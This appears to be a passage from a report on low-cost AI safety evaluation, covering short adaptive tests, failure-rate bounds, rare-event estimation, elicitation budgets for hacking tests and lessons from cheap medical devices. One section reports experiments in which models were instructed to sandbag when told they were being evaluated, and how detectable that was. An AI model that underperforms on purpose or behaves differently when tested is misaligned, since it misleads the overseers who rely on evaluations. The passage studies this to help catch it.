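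The HarmBench result looks better than the one from Spagliardi and colleagues, who calibrated on fewer than half as many models and used a different selection of HarmBench items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also guarded against items that look sharp by luck. They fitted the formula separately to two halves of their models and checked whether the 25 sharpest items in one half were still sharp in the other. With ordinary fitting, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. When the researchers added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards the average, those figures rose to 68% and 76%.

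The researchers have released their calibration and short tests, so a small developer can use them without paying to test 192 models. The short tests predict a model's score on the full benchmark well, but if that benchmark is a poor guide to how the model treats real users, the short tests are no better.

### Catching a model that behaves differently when tested

A calibrated test can also reveal strange patterns of answers. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones may have an ordinary total score, but its pattern of answers is very improbable under the formula. Examiners use the same idea, called person-fit, to look for cheating.

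To test whether the person-fit check catches sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for the type of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the check so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs that were cautious about one type of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs that were cautious throughout, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict model.

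Comparing a new 40-item result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. But these models were following an instruction, and a model that had learned in training to hide a difference could be much harder to catch.

The person-fit check used 196 items, and a ten-item adaptive test probably couldn't replace them, because it avoids the very easy and very hard items where an odd pattern would show. A developer that builds on a hosted model can also use a longer set to detect when the provider has changed the model, by saving its answers to 500 selected items and asking them again later. When the researchers tried to identify models from their answers this way, they got 13 out of 14 right.

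### Why agent tests shrink less

Shortening would be most useful for agent tests, where each attempt can cost a dollar or more, but it is also harder. These tests often have only 50 to 300 tasks, and few agents have attempted all of them, so there is little data for calibration. Success on one task is also a weak predictor of success on another. Across the eight benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30.

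The method in that paper keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This follows from the information formula, since *P*(1 − *P*) is highest at 50%. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the order of the agents largely intact, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could give a rank correlation as low as 0.54.

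The short test was much less accurate at predicting an agent's full score, especially when the calibration data didn't include the agent's scaffold. For those agents, it explained at most 65% of the variation in full scores, and on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web its predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every agent. A developer can use the short test to tell which of two agents is better, but not to estimate what percentage of the full set an agent would solve.

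The filter also needs results from five to fifteen agents on the full benchmark. At the median price of about $800 for a set of benchmarks, five full runs cost $4,000. The filter saves roughly $450 on each later agent, so the developer would have to test nine more to break even. For someone testing a single model, the filter makes sense only where per-task results are already public.

The filter creates a worse problem for dangerous-capability evaluations. It removes the tasks that hardly any agent has solved, because they don't help rank today's agents. But a new model solving one of those tasks might be the most important result of the whole evaluation.

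### When more tasks don't help

Adding tasks to an agent test isn't always useful either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They asked how much of the difference between scores would persist under new tasks and new scaffolds. For a ranking of models, they define reliability as

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n*<sub>t</sub> + *S*/*n*<sub>s</sub> + *R*/(*n*<sub>t</sub>*n*<sub>s</sub>))

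*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models. *T* is the variance that arises because different models suit different tasks, *S* is the variance that arises because different models suit different scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variance. *n*<sub>t</sub> and *n*<sub>s</sub> are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with *T* and *R* approach zero, but *S*/*n*<sub>s</sub> does not change. If *M* and *S* are equal and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67, however many tasks the developer uses. Four scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.8.

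On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks to a benchmark would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a scaffold can affect scores. On TAU-bench, a customer-service test, switching between the benchmark's own four scaffolds changed one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed which models scored higher. On another benchmark, which tests data collection, the scaffold handled so much of the task that a simple script without any language model scored 96.8, while two leading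 models scored 97.5. Adding more tasks of that kind would have made the scores more precise, but they would still have mainly measured the scaffold.

Many small developers don't need to rank models in general, because they deploy one model in one scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of such fixed combinations were very reliable, between 0.94 and 0.99. These developers should test in their own scaffold and can manage with the existing number of tasks. A developer that publishes weights can't know which scaffold people will use, so it learns more from a few tasks in several scaffolds than from many tasks in one.

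### Error bars and the rule of three

Ranking only compares models with each other. To judge whether even the best one is safe enough, the developer needs to estimate its failure rate and say how uncertain the estimate is.

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* random questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), and the 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way. A model that refuses 360 of 400 harmful requests has a refusal rate of 90%, give or take 3 points. Suppose a fine-tuned version refuses 348, or 87%. If the two versions were tested on different requests, the difference is 3 points give or take 4.4, which could easily be chance. Testing both on the same 400 requests costs nothing extra and lets the developer count the individual changes. Say the new version answered 20 requests that the old one refused, and refused 8 that the old one answered. The difference is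 then 3 points give or take 2.6, which is fairly good evidence that fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

This formula breaks down when the model never fails, because it gives a standard error of zero. The developer can instead ask how high the failure rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

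*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so after *n* random trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula and the earlier Sonnet 5.5 prices of 1.7 cents for a question with grading and $1.20 for an agent task without grading.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be | Possible failures in 100,000 uses | Cost as questions | Cost as agent tasks |
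|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 | $0.17 | $12 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $5 | $360 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $52 | $3,600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $516 | $36,000 |

A small developer can easily afford enough trials to show that a chatbot answering single questions fails less than 0.1% of the time, but for an agent it may only be able to afford enough to show a rate below 1%. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer that allows for one failure would need about 475 trials to show a rate below 1%.

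The developer can learn more for the same money by testing where failures are likely. Suppose 300 harmful requests produce no failures, and only one real request in 1,000 is harmful. Failures on harmful requests then affect at most 1% × 0.1% of all requests, or one in 100,000. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the harmful requests that real users send.

### What weakens the bound

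The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the items the failure rate is meant to describe, which adaptively chosen items are not. The adaptive test tries to select items that the model has an even chance of failing, so the model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to its failure rate on the whole benchmark. If a model passes all six randomly chosen items, the formula gives an upper bound of 39% on its failure rate, but it gives no valid bound when the six items were chosen adaptively.

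Evaluators can correct for how questions were selected if every question had some chance of being picked. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, start with a prediction of how the model will do on each question. When the model answers one, they divide the difference between the result and the prediction by the chance of picking that question, so that surprises on rarely picked questions count for more. This correction doesn't work with the standard adaptive rule, which always picks the most informative question and gives the others no chance. Hsu and Shekhar found that plain random sampling sometimes worked better even than a rule that gives every question a chance.

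Related prompts weaken the bound too. If a developer writes 30 templates and makes ten versions of each, the 300 results aren't independent, because a model that handles one version well probably handles the others too. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions per template and *r* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 300 prompts count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

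Missed failures have a similar effect. The smallest judge model in the SimpleAudit comparison overlooked or played down 44% of severe failures. If a judge like that finds no severe failures in 300 trials, the result is equivalent to only 168 clean trials, and the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 1.8%.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss harmful behavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also mattered. One harmless-looking change to a request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated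 chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A developer with money for 3,000 answers should therefore spread them over many differently worded requests before repeating any.

### Clean results on a task with several stages

Some dangerous tasks are too hard for a model to complete in any affordable number of attempts. Evaluators often split these tasks into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each one to see whether it can finish that stage. If the agent fails every time, the result looks reassuring.

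*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that how reassuring a test with no successes is depends on what happens after a failure. If all ten attempts fail at each of four stages, an evaluator who wants to be 97.5% confident has to allow for a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every stage, because 0.912<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.025. At that rate, the chance of passing all four in a row is 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.00006.

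If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Within 169 attempts, such a run could start at any of 166 attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 0.00006, or 1%. But if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it only has to pass each stage once. The same 40 failed attempts are then enough evidence to put the risk below 1% only if the agent makes at most ten attempts in total.

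A hacker who has broken into one machine can often stay there while working on the next, so the smaller number is probably more accurate for hacking. Both numbers also depend on the assumptions that the agent never does better in real use than it did in the test and that it can't skip a stage, and the test can't confirm either one.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

To measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 directly, a developer would need about 100,000 answers to see ten failures. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 need far fewer, but each requires extra access or assumptions.

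Angell and colleagues make failures more common, then correct for the change. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and collect answers from this altered version. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered version. Suppose 150 of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 3,000 times more likely to come from the altered version than from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then (150 ÷ 500) ÷ 3,000, or one in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

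The estimates agreed well with direct sampling and used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs the model's weights, so it suits a developer that fine-tunes an open model but not one that builds on a hosted model. If the altered version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original produces, the estimate will usually be too low. The judge's accuracy matters even more than usual, because if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true rate of one in 10,000 looks about eleven times as high.

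In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model instead of an altered version. They have it begin many answers, check its internal signals to see which are heading towards a failure, and spend more of the budget on continuing those. This method also requires access to the model's weights.

A developer without access to a model's weights could use RareTrap, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). It estimates the rate of a rare event by breaking it into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose 10% of prompts produce an unusually long answer. RareTrap generates more prompts like those, then repeats the process with the prompts that produced the longest 10% of the new answers. If 40% of answers exceed the length considered dangerous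 after three such steps, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04%. RareTrap has produced estimates from as few as 200 answers.

So far, Eshra and colleagues have tested RareTrap only on answers that are far too long or repetitive, which a program can measure on a smooth scale. Deception would be harder to grade this way. The prompts are also artificial strings of word pieces, and the researchers warn that the results don't estimate how often a failure would happen in real use. RareTrap can compare two models fairly, but it can't replace the rule of three for claims about how often users will see a failure.

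Other methods extrapolate from a small test set. A 2025 approach by Jones and colleagues, as described by Angell and colleagues, estimates the risk for each prompt in the set and uses the pattern among the riskiest to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates, and 30% of their reworded requests were enough to predict the worst cases in the other 70% quite well. But both parts came from the same collection. Real users may ask for things that nobody put in the test set, and a forecast from that set won't cover those requests.

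Red-teaming doesn't show how often a model fails, because red-teamers search for failures wherever they are easiest to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". But one failure is enough to show that a problem exists, and for some harms that is all a developer needs to know.

### Stopping a test early

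A developer can also save money by stopping a test once the result is clear. If the plan is to release a model only after 300 trials without a failure, testing can stop at the first failure. A model that fails 5% of the time would take 20 trials on average to fail. Stopping early doesn't affect the bound, since a model still has to pass all 300 trials to be released.

It's a mistake to keep checking the results and stop when they look good, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a number of trials fixed in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks.

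The sequential probability ratio test is an older and simpler method for choosing between two specific failure rates. Suppose a developer would accept an agent that fails 5% of the time and reject one that fails 15% of the time. After each question, the developer updates the ratio of how likely the results are at a 15% failure rate to how likely they are at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. Every success multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, and every failure multiplies it by 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3. The developer rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 18 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.105. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a good agent to about 5% and the chance of accepting a bad one to about 10%.

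Three failures in a row end the test, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With no failures, it ends after 21 trials, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 67. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used this method on agents for online shopping, customer support and coding, and reports 78% fewer trials. Bhardwaj also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", if the budget runs out before the test reaches either limit.

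A test that ends early shows only which of those two rates fits the results better. Twenty-one trials without a failure are decent evidence against a failure rate of 15%, but an agent with a failure rate of 5% could easily produce the same result.

With a very small budget, a strictly valid stopping rule may never end a test early. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) considers an agent that answers the same question up to 20 times, where the tester wants to stop once the most common answer is clear. At a 5% error rate, the paper's rule requires that answer to lead by 148 percentage points after 20 attempts. Even if all 20 answers agree, the lead is only 100 points, so the tester has to pay for every attempt.

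## What do tests miss when little effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities?

They mostly miss long tasks and rare successes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a break-in scores zero, the same as one that never found a way in. If a model succeeds about once in a hundred attempts, a test of only ten attempts will usually make it look harmless.

Drawing out a model's abilities costs money in four ways. Each attempt needs enough tokens for the model to explore, fail and recover. Rare successes show up only if the tester runs many attempts. Someone has to build or adapt a scaffold that suits the task. The most thorough testers also fine-tune the model on the tested skill, which takes example solutions, chips and a person who knows how to train models.

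A tight token limit can hide a model's abilities and even raise the cost of each success. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent had to build circuit simulations. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, it passed 1 of 48 runs, because it kept reaching the limit before it had written anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. That works out to up to 5.5 million output tokens per success at the lower limit and up to 450,000 at the higher one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation.

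### What larger token budgets reveal

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on short hacking tasks, it allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. The agent task priced earlier at $1.20 used only 540,000 tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular let agents take 1,000 turns. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

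These runs cost less than one might expect from their token counts. With a limit of 50 million tokens, they averaged around $10 each, and none reached $60. But five attempts at each of 71 tasks would still cost about $3,550.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to other fields, using up to 12 leading models and seven benchmarks. When the history grew too long, the scaffold summarised old parts of it. The scaffold also let the model submit another answer after a wrong one.

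| Benchmark | Usual published limit (tokens) | Limit tested | What the extra tokens added | Where scores levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Still rising for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Earlier for the two oldest models |
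| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For most models, between the two limits |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Within the usual limit |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | 8% of tasks solved only above 10 million | Still rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones (one long network attack) | – | 100 million | No complete solution below 30 million | Still rising for three of five models |

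Where the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving between one and two more problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a much larger gain on the two software benchmarks, about 25%. The figures differ because the summary measures the gain from a limit of 1 million tokens, while the paper measures it from the most generous limits in common use. A small developer whose limit is nearer 1 million tokens can expect to miss the larger gain.

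HealthBench shows that more tokens don't always help. AISI's explanation is that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent that can't tell when its answer is wrong gains little from more tokens.

The length of the task matters as much as the field. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also estimated that the best models complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million.

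A tester can use this relationship to set a limit before spending anything, by looking up how long each task takes a person. Copying the limit from an old paper is risky because the largest useful budget has grown over time. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports this growth, although it also finds that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it covers. A small developer's model may not benefit from 50 million tokens today, but the model that developer builds on next year probably will.

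### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues split each benchmark's full budget into ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. For the benchmarks that need tools, splitting raised scores only near the largest budgets, because a short attempt ended before the agent had made much progress.

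Scoring the best of ten attempts also assumes that the user can tell which attempt is best. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no idea which one is right, so ten attempts help that person much less than the score suggests. I would not apply a best-of-ten result from hacking to biology.

### When a 1% success rate is enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At $2 an attempt, one success costs $2 ÷ 0.01 = $200 on average. Half of all attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, which would cost $138, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 300.

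Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that testers should report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. On one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On another, which involved moving through a network, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The second challenge cost about four times as much to solve, even though its higher success rate makes it look easier.

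The same measure helps a tester choose a token limit. If the limit is too low, few attempts succeed and each success is expensive. If it is too high, the tester pays for agents to keep running long after a mistake they can't recover from. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success dips between these extremes, and a tester can look for that dip on a few tasks before running the rest.

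If a model never solves a task, testers can't calculate the cost per success, but they can use the rule of three to estimate a lower bound. After *n* failed attempts at *c* dollars each, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the expected cost per success is probably above *cn*/3, a third of the money spent. If a tester spends $3,000 on one task without a success, the average cost per success is probably at least $1,000, whereas spreading $1,000 evenly over 40 unsolved tasks gives a lower bound of only about $8 for each. Irregular therefore asks testers to state how much they spent before calling a task unsolved.

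All of this assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this assumption doesn't cover attackers who learn from each failure. They also recommend using most of the attempts on the hardest tasks, because results on easy tasks give little information about what a thousand attempts would achieve.

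An average success rate doesn't show how often a model solves each task. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 100 tasks and solves one. If it has a 1% chance on every task, it would solve about 63 of them given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves that one task and never the others, it would still solve only one. Trying more tasks of the same kind once each would not distinguish the two cases.

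Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. In four sets of public results, 16 attempts per task were too few to pin down the share of tasks that would still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with sampling noise removed, that share was uncertain by factors of 1.5 to more than 2,600. With 64 attempts per task, the uncertainty on the two mathematics sets fell to about 3%. So a tester who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do should repeat a smaller number of tasks many times. Estimating how often ordinary users will see a failure calls for many different prompts instead.

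AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. It cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% on public benchmarks. It requires more data when the success rate falls below 1%.

### Whose budget should the test match?

Irregular suggests basing the test on what the relevant attackers can afford. Criminals who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing can afford $100 or even $1,000 per success. A state attacking one well-guarded system has far more money but may get only a few attempts before the defenders notice, so the success rate matters more than the cost. Attackers may also have better tools than the tester, so Irregular recommends adding a buffer.

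If a success costs an attacker's whole budget on average, the attacker is less constrained than it seems. Suppose the attacker has $1,000, each attempt costs $2, and a success costs $1,000 on average. The attacker can afford 500 attempts and has a 63% chance of succeeding. To bring that chance down to 5%, the average cost of a success would have to be about $20,000. By the one-third rule, the tester would have to spend about $60,000 on that task without a success to establish this, which few small developers could afford even once.

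Some researchers object that testers have no natural point at which to stop trying to draw out a model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot set an upper bound on those abilities, because more training or a better scaffold might turn any failure into a success. If so, a tester with unlimited money could make every model look dangerous, and the results would not help anyone decide which models to worry about.

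The objection is strongest for fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more likely to do what it already could from training that adds new abilities. Good enough examples can teach a model to produce answers it would never have produced on its own. A tester who trains a model on expert solutions may therefore be measuring what it learned from them rather than what it could already do, and an attacker who already had those solutions would have much less need of the model.

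A test only has to find what a particular attacker could get out of a model, not everything the model could ever do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise aims to match the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, and says that going further would probably be too conservative. It doesn't specify how much effort is right in a given case.

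Before testing, a small developer can write down the threat: who the attacker is, how much they would spend, which tools they have, and how often they could retry. The developer might then find that a model passes against a lone criminal with $200 but fails against a group with $20,000. That result is more useful than "safe", and readers can object if they think the threat is too mild.

This reply works less well when the worry is the model's own behaviour, because there is no attacker whose budget could set the limit. In that case, the test should allow at least as many tokens, tools and hours as the model will get in its longest real job.

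### Why refusals don't count for downloadable models

With a hosted model, a tester can reasonably count refusals as protection if they hold up under attack. Users can train refusals out of a downloadable model, so a developer that plans to publish weights should judge the model by what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

The difference matters more as downloadable models improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish without human help. The UK AI Security Institute has compared downloadable and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts each at 2.5 million tokens. This is a fair way to rank the models, but the token limit is too low for a poor score to be good evidence that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

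Published weights also stay available while computing gets cheaper. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. The budget assumed for an attacker should therefore account for a few years of falling prices.

### Three cheaper remedies

A developer that can't afford long runs on every task can do them on a few and extrapolate. If the tester records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, one long run also shows whether it would have succeeded with a lower token limit. Five attempts at each of ten tasks would cost $500 at AISI's average of $10 per run. The best tasks to choose are those the model failed at a low limit.

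There is encouraging evidence that a model's average performance can be extrapolated from short runs. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so its maximum total was more than 1,000 times as many tokens. But the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is often what developers need to learn from a dangerous-capability test.

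Progress on individual tasks is unpredictable in other studies too. In *EdgeBench* (2026), average progress over 12-hour runs followed a smooth curve, but progress on single tasks stalled for long periods and then jumped. Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) that the early part of one agent's run predicted its later progress no better than assuming no further progress. Looking at several runs together did show which tasks had the most room for improvement.

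Extending the curve as a straight line will probably overestimate the model's abilities at very large token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but more slowly towards the end. For a safety test, overestimating abilities is better than underestimating them. Giving the model hints may improve the forecast. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted benchmark scores more accurately by also modelling how much help each model received, though it covered only five model families.

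Borrowing a published scaffold is the cheapest remedy, and good evidence supports it. McFadyen and colleagues got all the gains on their five non-hacking benchmarks with one simple scaffold in Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, using its standard method of summarising earlier history. They describe their results as a lower bound, since a scaffold built for a particular task might do better. As the CORE-Bench scores showed, a second scaffold can change the result a lot.

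A test without an agent scaffold is also worth running. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared a coding agent with simple repeated attempts at competitive programming problems. The repeated attempts solved more problems at every budget, and their advantage was largest when the budget was small. Those problems are short and self-contained, so the finding probably doesn't extend to breaking into a network.

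The third remedy is to add a safety margin to the measured score, or equivalently to set a stricter threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) suggests conservative thresholds when the elicitation is in doubt, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European code builds margins into its risk tiers. Margins are sound in principle, but there is little evidence on how large they should be. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend them because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin means little, however, unless a company has defined how much risk it will accept, and all twelve companies whose safety policies they assessed scored below 25% on this.

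In AISI's hacking tests, using 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million made the tasks that the best models could reliably complete about seven times longer, and about six times longer for one recent model. A developer that tests hacking at 2.5 million tokens could therefore multiply the task length it measures by seven as a first estimate of what its model could do with 50 million. That factor would be far too large for a test like HealthBench, where extra tokens added almost nothing. Multiplying a score of zero still gives zero, so a developer whose model fails every task should spend its remaining money on a few much longer attempts.

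## What do low-cost medical devices teach about cutting a test down safely?

A cheap medical device can work as well as an expensive one if its makers set a performance requirement before cutting the cost and then check that the device meets it. Even a good device can fail in a hospital that uses it differently. The medical studies below don't discuss AI, so applying their lessons to AI tests is inference, except where AI researchers have reached the same conclusion.

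### Starting from the essential function

Carlos Ghosn, then head of the carmakers Renault and Nissan, coined the term "frugal engineering" for achieving more with fewer resources. Companies that want to sell in poorer countries often strip expensive features from an existing product, whereas frugal engineers start from what the product has to do for its users and design it under a strict cost limit. The result can be better than the original in some ways. The Nokia 1100, a 2003 phone for developing countries, did little besides calls and texts, but it was durable and had a built-in torch. Nokia sold more than 200 million in four years.

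A cost limit alone doesn't ensure safety. The Tata Nano, an Indian car that Tata marketed as the world's cheapest, scored zero stars in crash tests, and some Nanos caught fire.

The essential function of a safety evaluation is to support a decision, such as whether to release a model or pay for a fuller test. Suppose a developer can't afford a hacking evaluation with 40 long tasks. If it kept all 40 but cut the tokens for each attempt, the model would run out of tokens before it could succeed, though the evaluation would still look complete. If the developer started from the decision, it might keep the five tasks closest to the threat it worries about and allow a realistic number of tokens for each.

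### A $10 lens and an $800 heart monitor

Cataract surgery removes the eye's clouded natural lens. Without an artificial lens, the patient needs thick glasses. An article published by the American Academy of Ophthalmology cites studies in which only half of patients still wore theirs after a year. The managing director of Aurolab, an Indian lens maker, and colleagues called surgery without a lens implant "only half an operation", according to Healio (2008).

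Imported lenses for cataract surgery cost about $100 each in the mid-1980s (Natchiar, Thulasiraj and Meenakshi Sundaram, 2008, *Cataract surgery at Aravind Eye Hospitals*) and $50 to $100 in the early 1990s (PBS, 2009). Aravind, a hospital group in southern India, could offer them only to paying patients. According to Seva Canada's *Who knew that little bits of plastic windshield embedded in people’s eyes*, the approach of David Green, a board member of the charity Seva Foundation, is to find the most expensive item, work out what it costs to make, and start making it for less.

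Aravind set up Aurolab in 1992 with Seva's support. Aurolab sold its first lenses for $10, and by 2008 they cost about $2. According to World Pharma Today, Aurolab kept the same material, machines, process and quality standards.

The evidence for the quality of Aurolab's lenses is good but indirect. Its lens was the first from an Indian manufacturer to get the CE mark, which shows that it meets European safety requirements. Natchiar and colleagues, who work for Aravind or its training institute, report that Aravind's Madurai hospital performed 73,323 cataract operations in 2007, with surgical complications in 1.6%, infections in 0.05% and corrective surgery in 0.4%. These figures reflect the surgeons as well as the lenses, and they include no comparison with imported lenses.

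Aravind looked for savings in the operating theatre too, where the surgeon's time is the scarcest resource. A surgeon with one table, one assisting nurse and one set of instruments can do one operation an hour. With two tables, two assisting nurses and six sets of instruments, the same surgeon can do six to eight, because the next patient is always ready. A small AI developer could similarly have somebody else run the tests and pick out the transcripts beforehand, so that a hired biologist can spend every paid hour judging answers.

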